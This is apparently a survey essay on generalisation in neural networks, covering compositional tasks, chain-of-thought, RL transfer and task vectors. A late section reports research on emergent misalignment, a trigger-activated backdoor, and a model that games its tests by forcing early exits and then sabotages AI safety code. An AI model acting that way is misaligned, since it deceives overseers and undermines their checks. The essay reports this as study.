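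One task in the COGS benchmark tests whether a model can handle phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects after seeing them only as objects in training. A transformer trained on the original data scored 0%. Earlier researchers had raised the score by adding phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to the training data, and thought this worked because it changed the order of words and variables. Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 32% when the added phrases appeared as both subjects and objects, though results varied a lot between runs. When the phrases appeared only as subjects, the score was 0.2%. If word order were the explanation, the second version should have worked equally well. The network seems to have needed to see another kind of noun phrase in both roles before it treated noun phrases as one category.

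Studies of images have found the same pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes image generators trained on four shapes in eight colours. For a fixed number of training images, showing more of the 32 combinations improved accuracy on the missing ones, while showing more images of each combination did not. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, also found that variety mattered more than the amount of data. Models that saw many combinations tended to develop internal states in which each concept adds its own separate component. Uselis and colleagues prove that a few combinations are enough for a model with this structure to get all the others right. Pretrained models such as CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests they have this structure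 only in part.

Scale can help too. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger models and more data were enough for generalising to new combinations in their tasks, provided that the training data covered the space of tasks well. This fits the results on variety, since larger datasets normally contain more combinations.

Adding up separate components has limits, however. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) analyses kernel models, a simplified mathematical stand-in for neural networks. Given an input with two parts, such a model can learn any training set, but on a new pair it can only add a value for the first part to a value for the second. This is enough for sums, but not for judging whether two items belong to the same group, even if training implies the answer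 (A goes with B, and B with C, so A goes with C).

To see why, suppose that A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and that a positive total means "same group". The totals for A–B and D–E must be positive, and those for A–E and D–B must be negative. But the first two totals use the same four values as the last two, so the two pairs have the same sum, which cannot be both positive and negative. Lippl and Stachenfeld also found that these models may partly memorise the training combinations or rely on shortcuts, even on tasks they can solve in principle. In their experiments, deep networks failed in the same ways.

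### When a new combination is not a new task

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found that many tests overestimate compositional generalisation because different combinations can amount to the same task. Their networks applied sequences of simple functions to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or picking the most frequent letter. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, "keep the vowels, then pick the most frequent letter" gives the same result as the reverse order, so a network that has learned one sequence can get the other right without combining the functions in a new way.

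The researchers compared direct models, trained only on final answers, with step-by-step models, also trained to write out the result of each function. On ordinary string functions, the direct models' accuracy rose from about 0% to about 80% as the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data rose from none to all. The researchers also used six random letter-substitution tables as the functions, so that no two sequences did the same thing. Direct models then scored exactly 0% on new sequences at every length from two to six functions, while step-by-step models stayed nearly perfect.

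Most of these networks had only three layers, but a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only a little otherwise.

Step-by-step models became less accurate as the functions' positions in the sequence differed more between training and test, for example when a function that usually came first in training usually came last in the test.

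### Prompts that break one of the rules

In SCAN and COGS, the rules behind the training data determine the right answer to every test item. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial languages that each obey two rules, then gave them prompts that already broke one rule, so that no answer could satisfy both. They checked whether the networks still followed the other rule.

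In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come before the b's, as in "ab" and "aaabbb". The prompt "bbaab" breaks the order rule, but adding one more "a" would still make the numbers equal. A transformer followed the equal-numbers rule on 66% of such prompts, an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) on 38%, and Mamba (a newer alternative to the transformer) on 30%. Random guessing would follow it on 15%. These differences did not show up on ordinary prompts, where all three models followed both rules perfectly.

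The transformer was not always best. In a language whose strings must contain an even number of a's, the LSTM followed that rule on 86% of rule-breaking prompts and the transformer on 45%, slightly below chance. But the transformer scored only 39% on ordinary prompts in that language, so it had failed to learn the rule. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest accuracy the network reached during training.

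The training data give such a prompt a probability of zero, so they cannot determine how it should continue. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that an ideal learner would prefer the simplest explanation of its training data, meaning the one that can be written as the shortest program, though no program can compute this ideal exactly. In the language of a's and b's, their transformer learned the easier rule first and then narrowed it down to the full language. In the parentheses networks of Li and colleagues, however, the favoured rule changed with the number of layers, which is a reason not to rely on a preference for simple rules.

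### Why longer problems are harder

Length generalisation is the ability to solve longer problems than those in training. One obstacle is how transformers represent the order of tokens. Developers usually give each token a position code. Absolute codes are different for every position, so a network trained on only 20 positions has never learned to use the code for position 21. Relative codes describe the distance between two tokens, so a longer text still uses many of the codes from training. Among Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models, those with absolute codes were more easily disrupted when functions moved to new positions.

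The way numbers are written also matters. The sum of 3,472 and 6,527 is 9,999, but the sum of 3,472 and 6,528 is 10,000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs. A model that writes the answer from left to right must therefore work out every carry before it writes anything. If it writes the units first, each new digit depends only on two input digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. The model must still find the matching digits in the two inputs. Cho and colleagues (2024) made this easy in *Position Coupling* by giving digits with the same place value the same position code. Their one-layer transformer, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, could add 200-digit numbers. This works because they built part of the method for addition into the codes.

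In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), three types of small model generalised better from large grid puzzles to small ones than from small to large. When trained on small grids and tested on larger ones, they lost between 40 and 59 percentage points. When trained on large grids and tested on smaller ones, two types lost 14 and 6 points, and the third gained 11.

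### Finding a route on a new map, or a longer route

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that tests new places separately from longer problems. A network receives two points on a grid with some roads blocked and must write the shortest route between them as a series of moves north, south, east or west. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* uses the same kind of test and compares it to learning to find short routes in New York and then receiving a map of Paris.

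The researchers first trained small transformers on random walks over all the maps, including the test maps, so that the networks learned which points were connected. They then trained the networks on shortest routes of up to 20 moves on only one map. On new maps, the networks found a shortest route more than 90% of the time for routes of familiar length. On longer routes, accuracy fell sharply even on the training map. The random walks were much longer than the routes, so unfamiliar sequence positions probably don't explain the drop.

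The network might fail on longer routes simply because they have more parts that can go wrong. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves of familiar length and tested the network on the halves separately.

| | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, if both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

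The network solved the halves of the longest routes almost as reliably as those of the shorter ones, but was much worse at producing the whole route. If it had joined solved halves as reliably as it did on routes of 21–30 moves, it would have got about 71% of the longest routes right. Keeping the shortest valid-looking answer from ten attempts raised the scores, but they still fell steeply with length.

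Adding routes of 32 and 34 moves, as about 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on 30-move routes to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 and 24 moves did little, even in much larger numbers, and adding routes of 80 moves made accuracy worse. For new maps, training on many different pairs of points worked better than training on many routes between the same points. With a small budget, one route per pair gave 94% accuracy, compared with 82% for 32 routes per pair.

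### Two accounts of written reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This can greatly improve length generalisation. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Cakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained networks to judge relations between points in a branching structure. Networks that answered directly rejected almost every true relation between points further apart than in training, while networks that wrote out their reasoning remained accurate. Researchers disagree about why written steps help and how far the benefit extends.

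Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that models mostly reproduce reasoning patterns from their training data. They trained language models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate result.

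When training contained every combination except "move, then move", the models got 0.01% of the missing combination right. They wrote the first step correctly every time and then got the second wrong. When training contained only one order of the two operations, the models answered questions about the other order perfectly but wrote the wrong intermediate step. The reason is that the order makes no difference to the result:

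- Replace, then move: APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN
- Move, then replace: APPLE → PPLEA → CCYRN

The models had carried out the order they knew, so their written steps did not match the question. This is one of the equivalences that Pruthi and colleagues warn about.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the loss on new problems is at most the training loss, plus a sampling term, plus twice the maximum loss multiplied by the distance between the training and test distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. When there is no overlap, the bound is at least twice the maximum loss, so it doesn't restrict the loss on new problems. The bound therefore limits the harm from small shifts, but it doesn't imply that large shifts must do more harm.

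Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, measure familiarity by the step instead of the whole problem. A model that has learned each kind of step can use the same learned predictor again and again, even if it has never seen the full sequence. Let T be the number of steps, k the number of tokens written at each step, B the maximum loss on one token, and Rᵢ the model's average loss on step i when all the earlier steps are correct. Then

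loss on the new task ≤ (B · k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

The proof is based on the first mistake the model makes. The model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability, so if it writes a wrong token, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is then at least log 2, which makes the average loss over the step's k tokens at least (log 2)/k. A step with a low average loss can therefore rarely contain a mistake. If no step contains one, the model reaches the last step with the right information. If some step does, the final loss is still at most B.

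The factor in front of the sum does not depend on T, but the sum has T terms. If B is 6.9, each step has 10 tokens and the average loss per step is 0.0001, the bound is about 0.2 for 20 steps and 0.4 for 40. Liang and colleagues construct a case in which the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, so no general proof from the step losses alone can remove this growth. The extra error from learning on a limited sample grows more slowly, as the square root of T/n, where n is the number of training examples for each step. If the total number of examples is fixed, n shrinks as T grows, and this error also becomes proportional to T.

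The theorem makes strong assumptions. The model's output so far must contain everything it needs for the next step, and the training examples for each step must come from the same distribution as that step in the new task. If the two distributions differ, the bound gains a term for each step that measures how much the model's loss could change between them.

The two theorems are compatible because an unseen combination has no overlap with the training data when the unit is the whole problem, but may overlap completely when the unit is the step. The disagreement is about whether models learn reusable steps. They did not in the "move, then move" test, probably because every training example that began with a move continued with a replacement. A model could ignore the second instruction in those cases and still get a perfect training score. This shortcut is much harder to learn with six functions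 instead of two, and the step-by-step models of Pruthi and colleagues handled new combinations almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues also found that including examples of the missing combination as about 0.015% of the data was enough to fix the problem.

Liang and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using chains of operations such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. The table shows the model's accuracy by chain length.

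| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, with written reasoning | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains, with written reasoning | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step chains, answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Written reasoning helped greatly, but its steps became less reliable in longer chains. If a chain succeeds only when every step is right, 99.3% accuracy on three-step chains implies about 99.8% accuracy per step. At that rate, the model should have got 98% of the nine-step chains right, but it got only 79%. A likely reason is that the model copied out the remaining operations at each step, and it had not seen a list of eight operations before. In a related experiment, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68% when the researchers removed the remaining operations and the current input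 from the written steps. The route-finding networks faced a similar difficulty because they wrote only their moves and had to work out their current position from them.

Zhao and colleagues are right that fluent steps don't guarantee a correct method, and that models can fail when the steps change. For example, their models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. The paper reports similar trends in fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. But the stronger conclusion in its title is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026, which needed long chains of correct steps that no one had put together before.

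### Software that divides up the task

If models are reliable on familiar steps, software could divide a new task into such steps for them. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tests this with a harness, the software that runs a model and decides what it sees. In this harness, a long document stays in the computer's memory, outside the prompt. The main model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. If the task is to count certain kinds of question in a long list, each copy labels a short stretch of the list and the code adds up the results. A list eight times as long needs more copies, but each copy still sees a short, familiar prompt.

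The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, its scores on the long versions rose along with its training scores. Without it, training scores often rose faster, but scores on the long versions improved less. The learned strategies also carried over to some new subjects, for example from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

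Transfer was weak when the new tasks required dividing up the work differently. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the stronger Qwen3.8-27B's average score only from 46.1 to 48.5, and three of the eight scores fell. Before training, using the harness lowered the weaker Qwen3-30B's average from 22.6 to 15.3, and training raised it only to 22.3.

Zhang and colleagues then used another AI model to design synthetic training tasks that required the same strategies as the eight benchmarks. Training on these tasks raised the stronger model's average to 58.5. The gain is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence of generalisation because someone had to know in advance what kinds of task the model would face and how to divide them up.

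The newly trained model again did worse when whole tasks were chained together. The researchers chose tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and put four in a row, so that each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks had been no harder in sequence, the model should have completed at least 90% of the chains, but it completed 55%. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47%, but further training on examples of handing over raised it to 77.5%. The same extra training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's score from 19% to 10%, probably because that model could not yet solve the individual tasks reliably.

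## What training on one task does to performance on others

Training a model on one task changes parameters that it also uses for others. A new skill may or may not carry over to other tasks. Unintended habits sometimes carry over too, such as one that happened to earn reward during training.

### Why reinforcement learning seemed to transfer better than imitation

In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own solutions and a program scores them. Mathematics and programming suit RLVR because a program can compare a final answer with a known result or run the code.

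The best-known evidence that RLVR transfers better than imitation is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%.

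One explanation is that imitation teaches every detail of the worked solutions, including "a king is 10", while RLVR rewards any method that gets the right answer. This explanation is incomplete, because a model that always counts a king as 10 also earns full reward in training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a different one. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it usually changes the model's outputs less than imitation does, and the size of that change predicts how much the model forgets. This explains why RLVR does less damage to other skills, but not why it would improve them.

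A stronger claim is that RLVR teaches general strategies, such as splitting a problem into cases, that are useful well beyond the training tasks. Several studies found such gains, for example that training on games improved performance on reasoning benchmarks. Other researchers argued that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already had.

### A strategy that disappeared on harder problems

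Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, built a task that shows which strategy a model uses. The model is given an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and must find several different inputs that produce that output. It can work backwards through the function, which they call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration.

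If the function changes each digit separately, deriving a five-digit output takes about five steps, while enumeration may have to go through up to 100,000 strings. For a ten-digit output, derivation takes about ten steps and enumeration up to 10 billion strings. A model can therefore solve short problems by enumeration, but not long ones.

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 50,000 of these problems. They used 18 functions in training and kept six for testing. When problems were the usual size, the model did well on the six new functions, scoring about 90% and using derivation 85% of the time.

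The model's performance fell when the problems also became harder, though it still scored above 80% when it had to find three to six inputs instead of two. On longer outputs, and on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, it used derivation less than half the time. In most of its failures, it kept guessing in a loop until it reached the length limit. Its score fell to 6% on the functions that change the length.

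The model had learned the right method, derivation, without finding a way to cheat in training, but it switched to guessing on the problems where guessing was least likely to work. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict the model's strategy from its activations. On the harder problems, the classifier did better than chance even at the start of the model's reasoning, before the model had written anything about the function. The choice of strategy may therefore have depended on how the problem first looked rather than on what the function required.

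Pang and Wang replaced half the training problems with ones that had a single solution. These were less like the test, which asked for several solutions, and were not clearly harder. Yet the model trained on this mix used derivation almost twice as often on the harder problems and scored much better on them, while its accuracy on familiar problems stayed about the same.

Their explanation starts from p, the probability that the model will eventually succeed from its current point in the solution. Each new token a changes p by some amount Δp. Pang and Wang show that the average training update, which raises or lowers the probability π of each token, is

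∇J = E[ Σₜ Δpₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where sₜ is the text so far and J is the expected reward. Even though the reward depends only on the final answer, tokens that bring success closer get more credit. A derivation step rules out many candidates at once, while a wrong guess rules out one. When a problem has only one solution, lucky guesses are rarer, so the difference in credit is larger. The result is exact for methods that estimate p at each step. The method that Pang and Wang used compares whole attempts with one another, and gives approximately the same update, up to a scaling factor, when it compares many attempts.

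If this account is right, other changes that penalise guessing should also help. Cutting the length limit from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens and adding restrictions on the digits both increased derivation. Training with three single-solution problems for every ordinary one produced the most derivation, but the model was more accurate when trained on an even mixture, partly because it needed practice at finding several solutions.

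The effects on ordinary mathematics were small. The original model averaged 35.1% over six benchmarks, the model trained only on the harder type of puzzle 35.9%, and the mixed model 39.8%. The largest gain was 15 percentage points on a 40-question competition, or six more correct answers. Pang and Wang chose a base model that could barely do the puzzles, so a stronger model might keep its strategy. Their result still rules out the general claim that a correct strategy learned through RLVR will transfer.

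### Textbook logic and everyday inference

Developers train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, largely on mathematics, science and code. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested whether this training helps with ordinary inferences. They wrote 200 short arguments that follow ten patterns, and asked seven open models, four of them reasoning models, whether each conclusion followed. Some patterns are valid in textbook logic but sound wrong in conversation, and others are the reverse.

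| Example | Textbook logic | Everyday inference |
|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the ground gets wet. It is raining, so the ground is wet. | Valid | Acceptable |
| Paris is not in Spain, so if Paris is in Spain, my car is blue. | Valid | Unacceptable |
| You must post the letter, so you must post it or burn it. | Valid | Unacceptable |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake. | Invalid | Acceptable |
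| It is raining, so it is raining and cold. | Invalid | Unacceptable |

Reasoning models were nearly perfect where textbook logic and everyday judgement agree, and much worse where they differ. In textbook logic, "if A, then B" means only "A is false or B is true", so it is true whenever A is false. On this pattern, known as vacuous truth and shown in the Paris example, reasoning models gave the everyday answer almost 0% of the time. Models without reasoning training, including some that shared a base model with a reasoning model, often came closer to everyday judgements when prompted to think step by step.

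A question about whether one sentence "follows from" another can reasonably mean textbook logic, so these answers are not simply mistakes. Ozeki and colleagues therefore repeated the test with instructions about which standard to use. They measured the difference between two shares, counting only arguments on which the standards disagree:

formalist bias = share of textbook answers − share of everyday answers

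When told to use formal logic, most models scored close to the maximum of 1. When told to answer as people naturally would, none scored much below −0.65, which corresponds to about 82% everyday answers if the model always picks a side. Two of the reasoning models stayed near zero, so they followed the wrong standard about half the time.

This looks like a skill that transferred too far, rather than one that failed to transfer. The evidence is only suggestive, because models without reasoning training also did badly on three of the patterns. Ozeki and colleagues took the "everyday" labels from the logic and linguistics literature and did not check them against a large sample of people.

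### Agents that learn from experience

An agent is a model that acts through software over many steps, for example by editing files and running tests. It can improve at a task by retrying it with a record of earlier attempts in its prompt, but it loses this improvement when the record is removed. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used a method called experience distillation to store the improvement in the model's parameters.

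Researchers gave one copy of a model the record of its past attempts at 749 programming tasks, and this copy proposed a better next action at each point in the record. They then trained a second copy to produce those actions without seeing the full record in advance. On those same tasks, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.3% to 51.4%. Training directly on the old attempts raised it only to 8.0%, probably because that also teaches the model to repeat its mistakes.

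After training, the model's success rate on 494 new programming tasks nearly doubled, from 4.62% to 8.84%. This gain of 4.2 points was less than a tenth of the 46-point gain on the training tasks, so most of what the model learned seems to have been specific to those tasks. The part that carried over was probably not knowledge of particular projects, because the gain was nearly the same on unfamiliar code repositories (4.2 points) as on tasks that used familiar repositories or libraries (4.3 points).

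An agent can also store experience outside the model. In *PreAct* (Li, 2026), an agent that operates a computer through its screen turns each successful run into a small program. The program checks that the screen looks as expected, performs the next click or keystroke, and returns control to the agent if something is wrong. On repeated tasks, these programs ran 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the agent.

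Li built a library of programs from six desktop tasks, but it showed no sign of helping an agent with 30 new ones. With the library, the agent completed 21, 15 and 14 of the new tasks in three runs, an average of 55.6%, compared with about 20 (67%) in a single run without it. That single run is not enough to show that the library did harm. Sometimes the agent picked a program that only sounded relevant. For example, it used one made for the Chrome browser on a task in the email program Thunderbird because both descriptions contained "open" and "message". The program's checks then failed, and the agent had wasted some of its limited number of steps.

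A stored program refers to particular buttons and text fields, so it is of little use on a different screen. Changing a model's parameters can also affect general habits, such as running the tests before submitting a repair. But the two results don't isolate the effect of this difference, because Gou and colleagues used 749 tasks and Li used only six.

### Tasks that no program can check

The mathematical proofs of 2026 show how far AI has come on problems with checkable answers, and some AI safety research can be made checkable too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and saw how the trained models scored on three to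 five benchmarks per behaviour.

The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw, for all ten behaviours, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which the humans submitted any. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the humans could not. Each winning method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score.

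Judgements about which research is worth doing are harder to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were confident. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

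The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were also among the best at agent tasks, scored near 50%, the score expected from guessing. Almost every model that Baig and colleagues tested was within two standard deviations of guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing gives a score between about 40% and 60% most of the time, so the test can barely distinguish even Fable 5 from guessing. The results are stronger evidence that models trail researchers than of how the models rank against one another.

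The test may account for part of the gap. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. With more time, the researchers and Fable 5 might judge the proposals differently.

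These scores, compared with the success of Chen and colleagues' agents, suggest that progress on open-ended tasks may lag behind progress on tasks that a program can check. We would expect such a lag if RLVR drives much of the progress and its gains are mostly limited to tasks with automatic checks and similar tasks. Some users' experience with GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

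A good reply is that which tasks count as "open-ended" can change. Nobody can write a perfect test for honesty, but Chen and colleagues' agents made models more honest by working on several imperfect tests at once, and the improvement lasted through long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. If people can keep building such sets of tests, training can extend to many tasks that now look impossible to check. Predictions of lasting gaps have also been wrong before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed no more actions than people to complete unfamiliar games, although the organisers had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

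The reply is persuasive for goals that several tests can approximate. It is weaker for research judgement, where it may take years to find out who was right. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also have a clear winning condition. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so someone still has to choose a good set of tests, which is itself an open-ended task.

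### An agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin, which was at the far right end of all 100,000 generated training levels.

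In the test, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the training data favoured the first over the second. Similarly, two rules fitted every training example for the parentheses networks of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues.

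The reward was correctly given for collecting coins, and the agent was still competent, unlike an image classifier that fails on blurred photographs. This kind of failure is potentially worse than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong aim can bring about more unwanted outcomes than an incompetent one.

Another of the paper's games shows how an agent can come to pursue a means as an end. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good policy. When the test levels had many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

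"Goal" here is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. The CoinRun agent may have learned only to keep moving right and avoid danger, without any internal state that represents the end of the level. Whichever description is correct, placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to get it in the test. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate, and for a model trained on many kinds of task there may be ambiguities that nobody has noticed.

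### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment in a paper of the same name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them.

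The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would wish for. On eight questions chosen to reveal the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the idea of AI ruling over people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. Misaligned answers were more common when the prompt asked for answers formatted like code, so the effect depended partly on how closely the context resembled the training data.

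The most informative comparison used the same flawed code with different requests. When the user said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, fine-tuning produced almost no misalignment, so the code alone did not cause it. The misalignment apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant, which was doing as users asked in the class version but secretly harming them in the other.

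In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present, and seemed normal otherwise. A developer who tested the model without knowing the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon showed that the effect does not depend on code or on large models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters.

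The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. Fine-tuning on harmful answers, such as bad code, could teach the model only to write bad code, or it could make the whole assistant more like a malicious or careless character. Either change would fit the fine-tuning data. Researchers at OpenAI found support for the second in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that was associated with morally dubious characters and became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening the pattern made answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

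Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why training produces the broad change rather than the narrow one. They tried to train a model to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere, which worked only when they penalised changes in its behaviour on other topics. The broad solution fitted the training data equally well with smaller changes to the parameters, and it was more stable when they disturbed those parameters. Ordinary training tends to find solutions of that kind, for much the same reason that an image classifier can learn to identify cows by the grass behind them.

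Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect without harmful examples to imitate. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks it could pass by cheating, for example by making a test program exit early with a success code. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

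The researchers then changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour on other tasks fell by 75% to 90%. As with the security class, a prompt that made the actions look permitted greatly changed how training on them affected other tasks.

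## How language models represent a task, and whether the representation can be moved

When a prompt sets a task by example, the model's parameters stay fixed, so its activations must carry the task. A task representation is an internal state that determines which mapping from input to output the model performs. Researchers look for it by copying activations from a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. If the model then performs the task, the copied activations were enough to specify it. Copying between different kinds of prompt also tests whether the same state has the same function in a new context.

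### Copying a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied a single activation, which they called a task vector. For the task of naming a country's capital, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt with examples and a stand-in question, such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Chile →".
2. Record the activation at the last arrow in one of the middle layers. This is the task vector.
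3. Give the model a new prompt with no examples, "Egypt →". When the computation reaches the same layer, overwrite the activation at the arrow with the task vector.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

If the vector represents the task, the model should answer "Cairo". Egypt does not appear in the first prompt, so the model cannot have found its capital there and stored it in the vector.

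LLaMA 13B named 17% of capitals correctly with no examples, 86% with examples, and 84% with only the vector. Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, the vector gave about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that examples did. Some results were much worse. The smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, correctly translated 76% of English words into Spanish with examples but only 26% with the vector.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted vectors into prompts whose examples showed a different task. In one test, the examples turned verbs into the past tense ("go → went"), while the vector came from a prompt whose examples turned them into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time, so the vector usually overrode the examples in the prompt.

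This method replaces everything at one position in one layer, so the vector may carry information besides the task, such as the format of the original prompt.

### Building a function vector from attention heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry a representation of the task. Each layer of a transformer adds its heads' outputs to the activation from the layer before, so a researcher can change one head's output and leave the others alone.

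For countries and capitals, the researchers ran a model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. Call a head's output a and this average ā. They then took prompts with the answers shuffled, such as "France: Lima, Peru: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Egypt:", which make the model less likely to answer "Cairo". They replaced a with ā in one head at a time and measured how much this helped:

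causal indirect effect of a head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, with a replaced by ā) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

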